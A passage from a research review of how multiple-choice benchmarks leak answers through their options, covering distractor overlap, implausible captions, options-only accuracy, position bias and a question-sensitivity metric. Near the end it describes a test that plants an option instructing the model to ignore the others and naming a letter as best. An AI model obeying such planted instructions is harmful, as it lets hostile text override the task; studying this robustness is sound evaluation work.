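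Using only two options removes both cues, because the difference between option A and option B is the same in either direction and the totals are always equal. Other cues remain. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. It reached 83% on the two-option version, where chance is 50%. The correct and incorrect answers must therefore differ in some recurring way that a model can learn from labelled examples. *Judging by the Cover*, an audit of surface features, suggests how widespread such differences are. It removed the answer pairs that most helped a classifier tell correct from incorrect answers by their surface features, until the classifier performed close to chance. This left only 476 of TruthfulQA's 790 pairs.

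There is less evidence that models relied on the odd-one-out cue in ordinary testing. TruthfulQA's creators compared models on the old and new versions and found that nearly all did better with two options. They reasoned that if the extra options had helped, capable models would have done better on the old version. This comparison could miss moderate use of the cue, because guessing is also easier with two options. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest would score 80% with two options and 68% with five. The cue could raise the five-option score by ten points, to 78%, and it would still be lower than the two-option score.

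Balepur and colleagues instead asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer TruthfulQA items from the options alone and then to guess the missing question. By majority vote, the three models could answer 83% of the items. After they set aside the items for which the guessed question matched the real one, 6% remained. They conclude that counting the items models can answer without the question greatly overstates how many contain a harmful shortcut. But a matching guess doesn't prove that a model used that question to choose its answer, because the models answered first and could have picked the odd one out before thinking of a question that fitted.

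One logical rule also works well on items like the goldfish example. If exactly one option is correct, two options with the same meaning must both be wrong. An option that implies another must also be wrong, because if it were true, both would be. The rule fails on the grain-boundary item because the stem asks for the best description, so more than one option can be true. "Exactly two crystals", "exactly three crystals" and "exactly two alloy crystals" all imply "at least one crystal", so the rule eliminates the correct answer and leaves a distractor.

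### Option-form cues in medical questions

A 2026 audit of medical image questions shows which cues test builders currently look for. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, screened six question sets for cues in the text and the options, including:

- option length and the position of the answer;
- mismatches in grammar or answer type;
- words such as "only", "never" and "always";
- options such as "all of the above";
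- words that the stem shares with an option;
- phrases about location or direction.

They then edited some items to remove a suspected cue while keeping the stem, the image and the correct answer. An average of 17 model configurations lost accuracy after each kind of edit:

| Cue removed | Items | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option uniquely longer or more specific | 306 | −6.58 |
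| Only the correct option has a phrase about location, direction or similar | 101 | −4.77 |
| Distractors made implausible by absolute wording | 101 | −3.50 |

With length and with phrases about location or direction, the correct answer stands out in form because it has something every distractor lacks. Absolute wording instead makes a distractor stand out, so the test-taker can discard it.

Some of the lost accuracy may come from better distractors. GPT-5.4 could remove a length gap by making the wrong options more detailed, which may also have made them more convincing. Wang and colleagues found that in the length-gap items, the share of models' choices going to edited distractors rose by 9.47 points, while the share going to untouched distractors fell by 2.87. The edits therefore drew models towards particular options and did not simply make the items harder overall. This pattern is consistent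 with models being attracted by either the length or the content of the edited distractors.

None of the listed cues involves overlap among the options. Single-edit distractors would pass most checks for these cues because they are near-copies of the key, with similar length and grammar.

No published study appears to have measured how often the overlap rule finds the correct answer in a text benchmark. The closest is *BenchMarker*, in which Balepur and colleagues used language-model judges to check up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks against 19 rules for writing questions. The five most common violations were ambiguous stems, indirect questions, unclear language, grammatical mismatches between stem and options, and implausible distractors. The main results give no separate rate for overlap, and none of the 12 benchmarks consists of single edits to a formal statement.

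The measurement would be simple for the benchmarks of Vaidya and colleagues. Their records include the logical formula behind the correct answer and every distractor, so a program could compute the totals for all 17,819 items without a language model.

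## Implausible and machine-written wording

Changing one relation can produce an absurd or ungrammatical distractor. A test-taker who notices the fault can reject that option without reading the stem, comparing the other options, or knowing the fact being tested.

The best-documented cases come from tests in which a model matches a photograph to its caption. One caption is true, and a program edits it to make the false ones. The photograph serves as the stem, so a "blind" model that sees only the captions should do no better than chance.

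### Captions that no photograph could match

ARO, a benchmark from 2023, tests attributes, relations and word order. To test relations, it swaps the two things a relation connects, which can produce captions such as "The grass is eating the horse." Only an animal can eat, so the reversed sentence is false of every photograph. Other benchmarks also have implausible captions, such as "Sheep is hardwood" in VL-CheckList and "Ground in a basket on the flowers" in CREPE. Some captions were ungrammatical, such as ARO's "Books the looking at people are."

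Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SUGARCREPE*, measured how much these faults give away. They used two text-only models: Vera, which rates how plausible a statement is, and a grammar model, which rates whether a sentence is well formed. Each model simply chose the caption with the higher rating. Hsieh and colleagues compared the results with those of 17 pretrained CLIP models, which did see the photographs. These are some of the scores, in percent:

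| Task | Better text-only model | Best of 17 CLIP models |
|---|---|---|
| ARO, relations | 61.7 (Vera) | 53.9 |
| ARO, attributes | 82.6 (Vera) | 63.4 |
| ARO, word order (COCO photographs) | 74.3 (grammar) | 44.9 |
| CREPE, swapped words | 70.8 (Vera) | 32.7 |
| VL-CheckList, relations | 85.7 (Vera) | 77.0 |
| VL-CheckList, objects | 82.5 (Vera) | 87.9 |

A text-only model beat all 17 CLIP models on nine of the ten tasks. The exception was VL-CheckList's object task.

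The horse-and-grass example is extreme. Each of ARO's relation items has two captions, so chance is 50%, and Vera scored 61.7%. By the standard correction for guessing, that corresponds to recognising about 23% of the false captions, so Vera could not reliably tell most of the swapped sentences from true ones. Implausibility still mattered as a cue, because Vera outscored the CLIP models, which got only 46% to 54% on the same items.

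These results show that a high score was possible without the photograph, but they don't show that CLIP models exploited the wording. A model that scores at chance has clearly not exploited it much. Training on captions with edited words, which some developers had used to try to improve CLIP, can lead a model to exploit it more. Hsieh and colleagues compared training on swapped words with ordinary training on the same photographs. Accuracy on swaps made by the older rules was 94.5% after training on swapped words and 68.8% after ordinary training. On their own, more natural swaps, the figures were 76.2% and 70.8%. They conclude that the models trained on swapped words had mostly learned to recognise faulty captions.

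### How SugarCrepe removed the absurd captions

Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement, SugarCrepe, in three stages. First, they had ChatGPT write false captions that were grammatical, made sense and described a different scene. For example, one original caption described a woman standing behind a fence and looking at an elephant. The old rule swapped the woman and the fence, so the fence was looking at the elephant. ChatGPT swapped the woman and the elephant, which produced a plausible scene of an elephant standing behind a fence and looking at a woman.

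Next, people compared the captions meant to be false with the photographs and removed any that were true. If the true caption mentions a man and a child on a sofa, changing "child" to "girl" may produce another true caption.

The third stage, adversarial refinement, removed items until the two text-only models were no better than chance. For each item, Hsieh and colleagues computed how much higher each model M rated the true caption T⁺ than the false caption T⁻:

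g₁ = M₁(T⁺) − M₁(T⁻)  and  g₂ = M₂(T⁺) − M₂(T⁻)

Both gaps lie between −1 and 1, so each item is a point in a square. They divided the square into a 100 × 100 grid and paired each cell with its mirror image on the opposite side of the centre. If one cell held 30 items and its mirror image held 12, they kept all 12 and a random 12 of the 30. After this, for every item in which the models score the true caption higher, there is another in which they score the false caption higher by nearly the same margin.

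Balancing the two models together is stricter than balancing them one at a time. Suppose that half the items have gaps of +0.4 and −0.1, and the other half have −0.1 and +0.4. Each model alone picks the true caption half the time, but the sum of their ratings is always higher for the true caption. The grid would discard all of these items, because their mirror cells are empty.

The final set has 7,512 items with two captions each. Vera scores between 49.2% and 49.6% on each of the seven item types, and the grammar model scores 50%. Humans score at least 97% on every type.

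The cleaned benchmark covers relations less fully than objects. Hsieh and colleagues left out items that exchange two relations within a caption, because the result is usually nonsense, and items that add a relation. They kept 1,406 items that replace a relation with a new one. Reversals like the one with the elephant count as swapped objects, the smallest type, with 246 items. Replaced relations and swapped objects were among the hardest types for CLIP models. The best score was 74.8% on replaced relations and 67.5% on swapped objects, compared with 96.9% on replaced objects.

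### Cues that remained in SugarCrepe

Refinement balances only what the two chosen models measure, and Hsieh and colleagues acknowledged that other cues might remain. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, found several. One of their tests used LLaMA2-13B, a general language model, to compute the probability of each caption C from its word fragments, or tokens, c₁ to cₙ:

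log P(C) = Σ log P(cᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

Every term is zero or negative, so a longer caption usually has a lower total. Dividing by the number of tokens gives an average that removes most of this effect. Udandarao and colleagues also trained a small model to write captions, fine-tuned it on captions from COCO, the photo collection that SugarCrepe uses, and then tested it without the photographs. The scores, in percent, were:

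| Item type | CLIP, with photograph | LLaMA, total | LLaMA, per token | Blind caption model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added attribute | 68.2 | 93.6 | 51.6 | 99.3 |
| Added object | 77.2 | 92.0 | 16.3 | 97.8 |
| Replaced attribute | 80.0 | 59.0 | 55.3 | 74.0 |
| Replaced relation | 69.2 | 67.4 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Replaced object | 90.9 | 46.3 | 43.2 | 71.6 |
| Swapped attributes | 64.0 | 69.5 | 71.5 | 78.4 |
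| Swapped objects | 61.4 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 74.4 |
| Average | 72.9 | 70.9 | 52.5 | 82.4 |

The "added" items are flawed because adding an object or attribute to a true caption nearly always makes it longer, so the shorter caption is usually correct. Neither Vera nor the grammar model rates length, and the grid did not remove this cue. LLaMA's per-token score is also a cue, since choosing captions by it scores only 16.3% on added objects and reversing those choices would score 83.7%.

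CLIP did worse than the blind models on these items, so it was not fully using the length cue. The replaced relations are more worrying for a test of relational reasoning. The blind caption model beat CLIP on them by 12 points, and length is unlikely to explain much of that gap, because LLaMA's total and per-token scores are similar. Some relations fit the objects in a caption better than others, and a model trained on many captions can learn which.

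The choice of filter model also matters. Udandarao and colleagues tested two models of the same kind as SugarCrepe's grammar filter, but trained on other language tasks. These averaged 67.8% and 68.5% across the seven types, compared with 52.7% for the filter. A larger text model, Flan-T5-XL, reached 79.5%.

### Why relations are hard to disguise

Later work confirms that replaced relations are especially easy to spot. In *Where Does Composition Break?*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) made false captions by changing exactly one object, attribute or relation, and kept only those that two language models gave nearly the same likelihood as the true caption. Even so, GPT-2, a third language model, gave a higher likelihood to the true caption in 70% to 75% of pairs with a replaced relation, compared with 60% to 66% for attributes and 53% to 62% for objects. The grammar model was near chance,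 at 42% to 53%, so the remaining cue was mainly plausibility.

Part of the difference may come from the filter. Gandhi and colleagues allowed the natural log-likelihoods of the two captions to differ by up to 5 for objects and attributes but up to 8 for relations, because changing a relation tends to alter the sentence more. A gap of 5 means one caption is about 150 times as probable as the other, and a gap of 8 about 3,000 times. A stricter limit for relations would have weakened the cue but left fewer usable distractors.

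Gandhi and colleagues then removed questions until a grammar model, Vera and GPT-2 all scored close to 50%. This left only 27% to 45% of the questions, depending on the type of caption. Human annotators still chose the true caption about 94% of the time in a sample of the final questions. The questions are balanced for those three text models, but SugarCrepe's history suggests that another model could detect cues they missed.

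Photographs of real scenes make the problem worse, because their true captions describe things that happen and are therefore usually plausible. *Auto-Comp* (Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki, 2026) avoids this by using invented scenes. A program combines everyday objects with one of four relations (over, under, left of and right of), and an image generator draws the result. The false caption swaps the two objects, so "a chair on top of a table" becomes "a table on top of a chair". Both captions use the same words, and because the scene is invented, the true one need not be more plausible. A language model that saw only the captions scored 51.2% on two-object items, where chance is 50%. Sbrolli and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is free of linguistic artefacts, but a test with one blind model is not enough to establish that. The method also depends on relations that make sense between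 almost any two objects. "Treats" and "encodes" do not, so far fewer medical facts can be reversed into sensible statements.

*CompoSET* (Delisle and Perona, 2026) addresses the wording cue through its scoring. Delisle and Perona edited the picture as well as the caption, so each item has two pictures and two captions, and each caption is true of a different picture. A model gets credit only if it matches both pairs correctly. If it always chooses the more natural caption, it gets one picture right and the other wrong, and scores zero. A text benchmark could do the same with two question stems that share the same options but have different correct answers.

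On What's Up, an older test, CLIP chose the correct caption 92.2% of the time when it contained "on" but only 22.3% when it contained "under". A model like this would score well on a test whose correct captions mostly contain "on". All 22 CLIP-style models tested on CompoSET scored below the 16.7% expected by chance, with the best at 13.9%. But the paired pictures differ in only about 8% of their pixels on average, so the models probably failed some items because they missed a small visual change.

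### When a language model writes the distractors

Fluent false captions created a new difference between right and wrong answers. In SugarCrepe, people wrote the true captions and ChatGPT wrote the false ones. Fine-tuning on human captions from COCO raised the blind caption model's average from 79.0% to 82.4%. A difference in writing style would explain this gain, but the model could also have learned what COCO photographs usually show.

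Some text benchmarks are more exposed to this problem than others. In the medical questions of Yang and colleagues, the key came with the original question and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the distractors, so style could distinguish them. Vaidya and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reword all four options, so the same model worded the key and the distractors.

Even when the options are single names, the correct one can be easier to guess because it is more common in text. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, searched large text collections for passages related to an item's options and counted how many passages were closest to each option. The correct answer tended to have the most passages. Always choosing the option with the most passages, without reading the stem, beat random guessing by up to 9.0%. The pattern was often the same whether language models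 or experts wrote the distractors. Distractors drawn from neighbours in a knowledge graph could make guessing even easier, because a graph lists rare entities alongside famous ones. In the betaxolol item, a guesser who picked high blood pressure over keratosis follicularis because it is the better-known disease would be right.

A model might also have an advantage on distractors that it wrote itself. Ovcharov (2026) tested this in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, using questions from Ukraine's examination for judges. The original human-written questions already include distractors made by one-word edits. One question asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct answer is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and a distractor replaces the Ukrainian word for "minor" with a similar-looking word for "various". Someone who remembers the wording of the Civil Code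 can reject this distractor without reading the question.

Ovcharov had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write new distractors for 113 questions, and a second model checked that each was wrong. With the stem hidden, Sonnet 4.6 answered 43 of the new items correctly (38.1%, 95% interval 29.6% to 47.3%) and 31 of the originals (27.4%, 95% interval 20.1% to 36.3%). Chance is 25%. The intervals overlap, and Ovcharov doesn't treat the difference as established.

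If the difference is real, it cannot be explained by Sonnet preferring its own style, because Sonnet wrote the wrong options and such a preference would have lowered its score. There is evidence that models favour writing from their own model family. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), models ranked eight answers to medical questions, and judges placed answers from their own family 1.27 positions closer to first than other judges placed the same answers. That may reflect shared ideas about what makes a good answer rather than recognition of style, but either would draw a model towards its own distractors.

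A gain would more likely come from knowledge. A model asked for a false statement will usually write one it can tell is false, and each option in the legal exam is a complete claim that a reader can judge without the question stem. Alternatively, the new distractors may have been weaker, which would help any model. Testing models from other families on the same 113 items would help separate these explanations. DeepSeek-V3 showed no large advantage on its own distractors in Yang and colleagues' tests, but those included the stem.

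Evidence from tasks without answer options is mixed. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a test of how well models use software tools, compared each model's success on tasks written by its own family with its success on the rest. The average difference was 0.5 points, but individual differences ranged from −19.0 to +28.2. Some of this spread may reflect how hard each family's tasks were. GLM-5.1 succeeded on 71.9% of its own family's tasks and 46.4% of the others, which raised its overall score to 50.3%. Without its family's tasks, it would have lost its clear lead over the third-placed model. A model can therefore gain enough from its own family's tasks to change its ranking even when the average difference across models is near zero. This supports Ovcharov's advice not to write distractors with a model from a family that the benchmark will test.

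## What the options alone give away

Searching the options for overlap, odd-one-out or wording cues misses any other kind of cue. Hiding the stem tests for all cues at once, including ones no one has identified. If a model that sees only the options picks the key more often than chance, something in the options points to the key. The share of items the model gets right without the stem is its options-only accuracy. Researchers measure this either by prompting an existing model with the stem removed or by training a model on the options of some items and testing it on the rest.

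### Prompting a model without the stem

Ovcharov ran the prompting test on the whole Ukrainian judges' examination, which has 11,990 four-option questions. He told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, that it could not see the question and asked for the letter of the option most likely to be correct. Haiku answered each item eight times, with the options in random order, and chose the correct option 38.3% of the time.

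The average score of 38.3% combines items where the options drew Haiku to the key with items where they drew it to a distractor. A blind guesser would get all eight attempts right with probability (1/4)⁸, or on about 0.2 items in the whole examination, but Haiku did so on 1,419. A guesser would get all eight wrong on about 10% of items, but Haiku did so on 29.3%.

Simple rules did much worse. Always choosing the longest option scored 27.8%, and choosing the one with the most words scored 30.1%. Ovcharov also searched 280,059 texts of Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of each option, to test whether examiners had copied the key from a statute and invented the rest. The search found exactly one option in 19.6% of items, and that option was the key in 65.1% of those. The search therefore identified the key in 12.8% of all items, which Ovcharov takes as evidence that Haiku did not succeed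 by recognising quotations. But this figure counts every other item as wrong, and guessing blindly on those would raise the score to about 33%, most of the way to Haiku's result. A sample of about 200 items supports Ovcharov's conclusion better. Haiku did somewhat better on keys that quote a statute and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did somewhat worse, but neither difference could be distinguished from chance.

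Models often score high on general benchmarks too when given only the options. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Question Really Matter?*, tested 17 open models on six benchmarks. They left out chat models, which may refuse to answer when there is no question. On HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most sensible continuation of a short passage, InternLM-2.5-7B scored 89.2% with the passage and 74.9% without it. Qwen2-72B scored above 50% on four of the six benchmarks with only the options. In algebra and logic, where the options are often numbers or "true" and "false", all the models scored close to chance.

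Cao and colleagues attribute most of this to contamination, the presence of test items in the models' training data. When they replaced each item's distractors with wrong options from other items on the same subject, Qwen2-72B's options-only accuracy on MMLU fell from 48.8% to 35.3%, so more than half of its advantage over chance depended on the original set of options. When they trained LLaMA-2-7B on the test items from 15 MMLU subjects, its options-only accuracy rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects and from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 others.

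The training experiment shows that memorised items can produce high options-only scores, but not how much the 17 models had memorised. The replacement experiment is also ambiguous. If the distractors are edited copies of the key, swapping them for unrelated wrong answers removes both the overlap cue and any memorised combination, and a model that relied on either would lose accuracy.

The judges' examination has been public since July 2024, so newer models may have seen it. Ovcharov tested memory more directly by hiding one distractor and asking the model to reproduce it, reasoning that nobody could derive an examiner's invented wording from the law. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced it almost word for word in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, which suggests some exposure. With the stem hidden, neither model did better on the items whose distractor it had reproduced than on the others. The intervals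 for this comparison are 34 points wide for Gemini and 38 for GPT-5.4, so a moderate effect of memory remains possible.

A model can also infer the likely question from the options and then answer it. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur et al., 2026) reports this strategy in models' written reasoning.

All of these routes need options with some content of their own. LEXam, a test based on Swiss law exams, has 1,655 four-option items whose options only refer to numbered statements in the stem, such as "i and iii". GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each scored 22.8% on these items with the stem hidden, compared with 81% for GPT-5.6 and 64% for Sonnet 4.6 with it visible. The prompting test therefore gives roughly chance accuracy (25%) when the options contain no clues to the answer.

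### Training a classifier on the options

Prompting a model reveals only the cues it can already use. Chandak and colleagues instead trained Qwen3-4B to pick the key from the options alone. They used a benchmark's own training items where these existed. Otherwise they trained on a random half of the test items and measured accuracy on the other half. The last column below applies the standard correction for guessing so that benchmarks with different numbers of options can be compared.

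| Benchmark | Chance (%) | Options-only accuracy (%) | Corrected for guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51 | 46 |
| TruthfulQA, two options | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 87 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag | 25 | 93 | 91 |

MMMU-Pro questions are about images, but the classifier saw neither the image nor the question. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag with flawed items removed. Without the context, prompted models score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the trained classifier scored higher on GoldenSwag. Prompting and training also gave different results on MMLU-Pro, where Qwen3-4B scored 23% when Chandak and colleagues only prompted it and 41% after training.

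Each of these scores is a lower bound on how separable the options are, because a better classifier might find cues that this one missed. The two-option case shows this exactly. Let P be the probability distribution of the ordered pair of options when the key comes first, and P′ the distribution when it comes second. If both orders are equally likely, the best possible accuracy is

½ + ½ TV(P, P′)

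Here TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. No classifier can exceed this limit, and most do not reach it. An accuracy of 83% on two-option TruthfulQA therefore implies that the distance is at least 0.66, apart from sampling error.

Chandak and colleagues also call their scores a lower bound on the share of questions that a model can solve without the stem. The raw scores are too high to be a lower bound because they include lucky guesses. For MMLU, the score corrected for guessing, 19%, is a fairer estimate than the raw 39%.

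A low score is weak evidence that a benchmark's options contain no cues to the answer. Chandak and colleagues repeated the test with DeBERTa, an older and much smaller model than Qwen3-4B. DeBERTa did about as well as Qwen3-4B on MMLU, HellaSwag and two-option TruthfulQA. It learned nothing on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, apparently because it could not handle ten options, so testing with DeBERTa alone would have missed the cues in MMLU-Pro.

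MMLU-Pro expanded MMLU's four options to ten, using GPT-4 Turbo to write the extra distractors. A blind guess became much less likely to succeed, but the classifier's score rose slightly, from 39% to 41%, and its score corrected for guessing nearly doubled. In one biology item, the key lists six parts of a cell and each of the nine distractors lists three. In a chemistry item about entropy, the key is "0" and every distractor has the unit J/K. MMLU-Pro also changed the mix of questions, so the new distractors may not account for the whole rise.

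One reason for such a rise is that distractors from language models resemble one another. Zotos and colleagues had several models write distractors for existing questions and found that each model's distractors overlapped far more with other models' distractors than with the human-written ones. When a model adds six options to a human-written item, the correct answer sits among options in a different style, and the classifier has more examples to learn that style from.

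The options can still give away the answer when one model writes all of them. YourBench, a tool that generates tests from documents, uses a language model to write the question, the key and the distractors. On its imitation of MMLU, the classifier reached 61%. The model must therefore write true options differently from false ones, perhaps because it copies or condenses the document for the key but has to invent the distractors. This makes it less reassuring that GPT-4.1 reworded all four options in Vaidya and colleagues' benchmarks, though their key and distractors at least start from formulas of the same shape.

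### Separating position habit from content

A model can beat chance without reading the options if it favours the position where the correct answer most often appears. Ovcharov found a clear case when testing models on the 8,128 examination items left after a filter removed those Haiku could guess. With the stem hidden, Llama 3.1 8B answered A on 92% of items and scored 29.2%, above DeepSeek R1's 25.7%.

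The correction is to work out what the habit alone would earn. Let pⱼ be the share of the model's answers that go to slot j, and gⱼ the share of items whose key is in slot j. If the answers have nothing to do with the options' content, the expected accuracy is

H = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + p₃g₃ + p₄g₄

In these items the key is at A, B, C and D in 29.0%, 24.5%, 24.1% and 22.3% of cases. Llama answered A, B, C and D in 92%, 0%, 7% and 1%, so

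H = 0.92 × 0.290 + 0 × 0.245 + 0.07 × 0.241 + 0.01 × 0.223 ≈ 0.286

Ovcharov's unrounded figure is 28.7%, which leaves half a point of Llama's 29.2% to explain. The same subtraction for other models gives:

| Model | Options-only accuracy (%) | Expected from habit (%) | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5 | 25.0 | +26.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 49.3 | 25.3 | +24.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 34.9 | 24.4 | +10.5 |
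| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0 | 23.8 | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.4 | 24.3 | +3.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7 | 24.2 | +1.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2 | 28.7 | +0.5 |

A habit of picking one position can also hide a model's ability. Sonnet 4.6 prefers D, which is the correct answer least often, so it would score below 25% if it answered from habit alone.

Subtracting H requires only one run, but it relies on the model's overall answer pattern, which content also influences. Ovcharov therefore ran a stricter check on 400 items without estimating the habit. Each item appeared four times, with the key at A, B, C and D in turn and the distractors in the same relative order.

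Suppose that a model ignores what the options contain, and let qⱼ be the probability that it chooses slot j. When the key is in slot j, the model is correct exactly when it happens to choose j, so its accuracy with that placement is qⱼ. It must choose some slot every time, so

q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ = 1

If a model chooses by position alone, its accuracies with the key in each of the four slots add up to 100% and average 25%, however strongly it prefers one slot. For example, a model that always answered A would score 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%. If the sum exceeds 100%, the content must have helped the model find the key.

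| Model | Sum of the four accuracies | Mean (%) | 95% interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 1.085 | 27.1 | 23.9 to 30.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.427 | 35.7 | 32.5 to 38.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 2.009 | 50.2 | 46.1 to 54.2 |

Amazon's Nova Pro can't be told apart from a model that ignores content. Sonnet 4.6 uses the content of the options but also strongly favors some answer positions. It was right 12.2% of the time when the correct answer was at A and 65.0% when it was at D. GPT-5.6 has almost no position preference, and its accuracy stayed near 50% wherever the correct answer was.

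The sum also gives an estimate of how often a model recognises the key. If it does so on a share r of items and follows its habit on the rest, its accuracy with the key in slot j is r + (1 − r)qⱼ, and its accuracies for the four slots add up to 1 + 3r. This puts r at about 34% (1.009/3) for GPT-5.6 and about 14% for Sonnet 4.6.

Sonnet's results don't fit all-or-nothing recognition. If they did, its accuracy at each slot would exceed its overall rate of picking that slot by the same amount, about 11 points. The gap was 4.5 points at A (12.2% against 7.7%) and 20 points at D (65.0% against 45.0%). The options' content seems to have shifted Sonnet slightly towards the key, and to have changed its answer more often when the key was in a slot it already tended to pick. An options-only test with a single order can therefore make the same cue look weak or strong, depending on where the key is.

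A model can use the content of the options and still get a sum of 1. For example, a model that always picks the longest option, whatever its slot, will get a sum of 1 if the key is the longest in a quarter of the items. The check only detects content that leads to the key on balance. Haiku's split between items it always got right and items it always got wrong shows how much can cancel out.

Shuffling the options is an easier safeguard that spreads the correct answers across the positions. When Cao and colleagues shuffled the options, the average options-only accuracy of their 17 models on ARC-Challenge, a science test, fell only from 38.37% to 38.19%. A preference for certain positions therefore explains little of the high scores across those models, although gains for some models could have offset losses for others.

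### Labels and worked examples

A preference for the first option could be a preference for the first slot or for the letter A. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues traced such preferences to the label itself, which models tend to produce regardless of the option's content. If the label were the whole explanation, changing it should change the preference. Ovcharov replaced the Latin letters with Cyrillic letters and then with digits. Sonnet 4.6 picked the first slot 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits, so its avoidance of that slot did not depend on the letter. Its preference for the last slot did change, from 41.5% with Latin letters to 47.7% with Cyrillic letters and 31.0% with digits. Options-only accuracy changed little, by at most 1.8 points for any of the three models.

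Labels matter much more when the prompt includes worked examples, as many benchmark prompts do. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) introduced NonsenseQA, a test whose questions and options are strings of random words. A program picks the correct answer at random, so a model can only guess and should score about 25%. The researchers gave 13 open models five worked examples before each question and put the correct answer in the same chosen position in the examples and the question. All 13 averaged at least 40%, and some had a median above 95%, because they followed the position of the answers in the examples. GPT-OSS referred to those answers in its written reasoning.

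Nowak and colleagues then put an identical dash in front of every option and had the models write out the chosen answer in full, which a separate program matched to the closest option. Median accuracy on the nonsense items fell by 12.5 to 52 points. Several models came close to 25%, but some stayed around 50%, so the position of the earlier answers still helped them even without letters. On CommonsenseQA, the same change made accuracy less dependent on the correct answer's position for nearly all the models.

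Worked examples in an options-only test could teach the model which slot holds the key. Ovcharov's prompts had no worked examples. If a tester wants to include them, their keys should be spread over the slots in a pattern unrelated to the item that follows.

### Measuring how much the question adds

Options-only accuracy comes from a separate run in which the model never sees the question, so it doesn't show how much the options influenced a particular answer in the ordinary run. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* (Cho, So and Lee, 2025; ICLR 2026) proposes a way to measure this influence from the probabilities a model assigns to the options.

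They score each option x twice, once with the question and once with the question replaced by an empty string. Call the scores s(x) and s₀(x). These are usually logarithms of probabilities. If x₁ and x₂ are the model's two highest-scoring options in the ordinary run, the lead of x₁ over x₂ splits into two parts:

Δchoice = s₀(x₁) − s₀(x₂)

Δquestion = [s(x₁) − s₀(x₁)] − [s(x₂) − s₀(x₂)]

Cho and colleagues call a decision choice-sensitive if Δchoice is the larger part. Across models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, roughly 20% to 40% of decisions were choice-sensitive when the prompt listed the options. The share was 50% to 60% in the older cloze format, where the model scores each option's text separately as a continuation of the question.

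A choice-sensitive decision can be correct. On MMLU with lettered options, 23.6% of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's decisions were choice-sensitive, and 60% of those were right, compared with 70% of the others. In the cloze format, only 32% of its choice-sensitive decisions were right. The listed options tended to steer the model toward the correct answer, as one would expect on a benchmark where a classifier can partly identify that answer from the options alone.

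Their replacement metric is the Normalized Probability Shift by the Question, or NPSQ:

NPSQ(x) = [log P(x | Q, C) − log P(x | C)] / [−log P(x | C)]

Q is the question and C is the set of options. The model's answer is the option with the highest NPSQ, meaning the option whose probability the question raised most relative to how far it could rise. The invented numbers below show how this can change the answer.

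| Option | Probability without the question | Probability with it | NPSQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.36 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Third and fourth | 0.10 each | 0.05 each | −0.30 each |

Ordinary scoring picks the first option. NPSQ picks the second because the question doubles that option's probability and lowers all the others. The decision is also choice-sensitive, since the first option's lead comes entirely from the options.

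Cho and colleagues tested the NPSQ metric by replacing one distractor with "Hello, everyone," a very common phrase. In the cloze format, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chose it on 93.2% of HellaSwag items under ordinary scoring and on fewer than 0.2% under NPSQ. In the lettered format, they used an option containing an instruction to ignore the others and a statement that a particular letter was the best answer. On MMLU, 27.5% of answers went to that option under ordinary scoring and 10.1% under NPSQ.

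NPSQ is less suitable when the options alone identify the key. Suppose a model gives the key a probability of 97% with the question hidden and 95% with it visible, and the other three options share the rest equally. The key's NPSQ is −0.68 and each distractor's is 0.11, so the metric marks the model wrong although it is almost certain of the correct answer. Single-edit distractors could often cause this problem, because a model can see the overlap among them before it reads the stem. A low NPSQ score on such items would mean the question added little, but it wouldn't show whether the model had the knowledge to answer without the cue.

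### Benchmarks built by changing relations

Tests that match captions to photographs provide something close to an options-only score, since their blind models receive only the captions. Less evidence is available for benchmarks made from graphs and ontologies, as neither Jo and Choi nor Vaidya and colleagues report a score with the stem hidden.

Jo and Choi took precautions against cues in the options. The systems that search the graph do not see the options until the last step, so the options can't steer the search. But the model sees all five at that step, and the models that answered without the graph saw them from the start. The run that replaced names with codes is the closest to an options-only test. The models' low scores there suggest that an option's position or form gave them little help. The codes would also have removed any cue in the names themselves, such as one famous disease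 among several obscure ones, so the run does not test for such cues.

The 20% expected from a blind guess among five options can be too low a baseline for the missing test on HiddenPathQA, because the key is at b in 26.0% of items. A model with a habit of answering b could beat chance by up to six points without reading anything. Ovcharov's correction for habit, or the forced placements, would remove this advantage.

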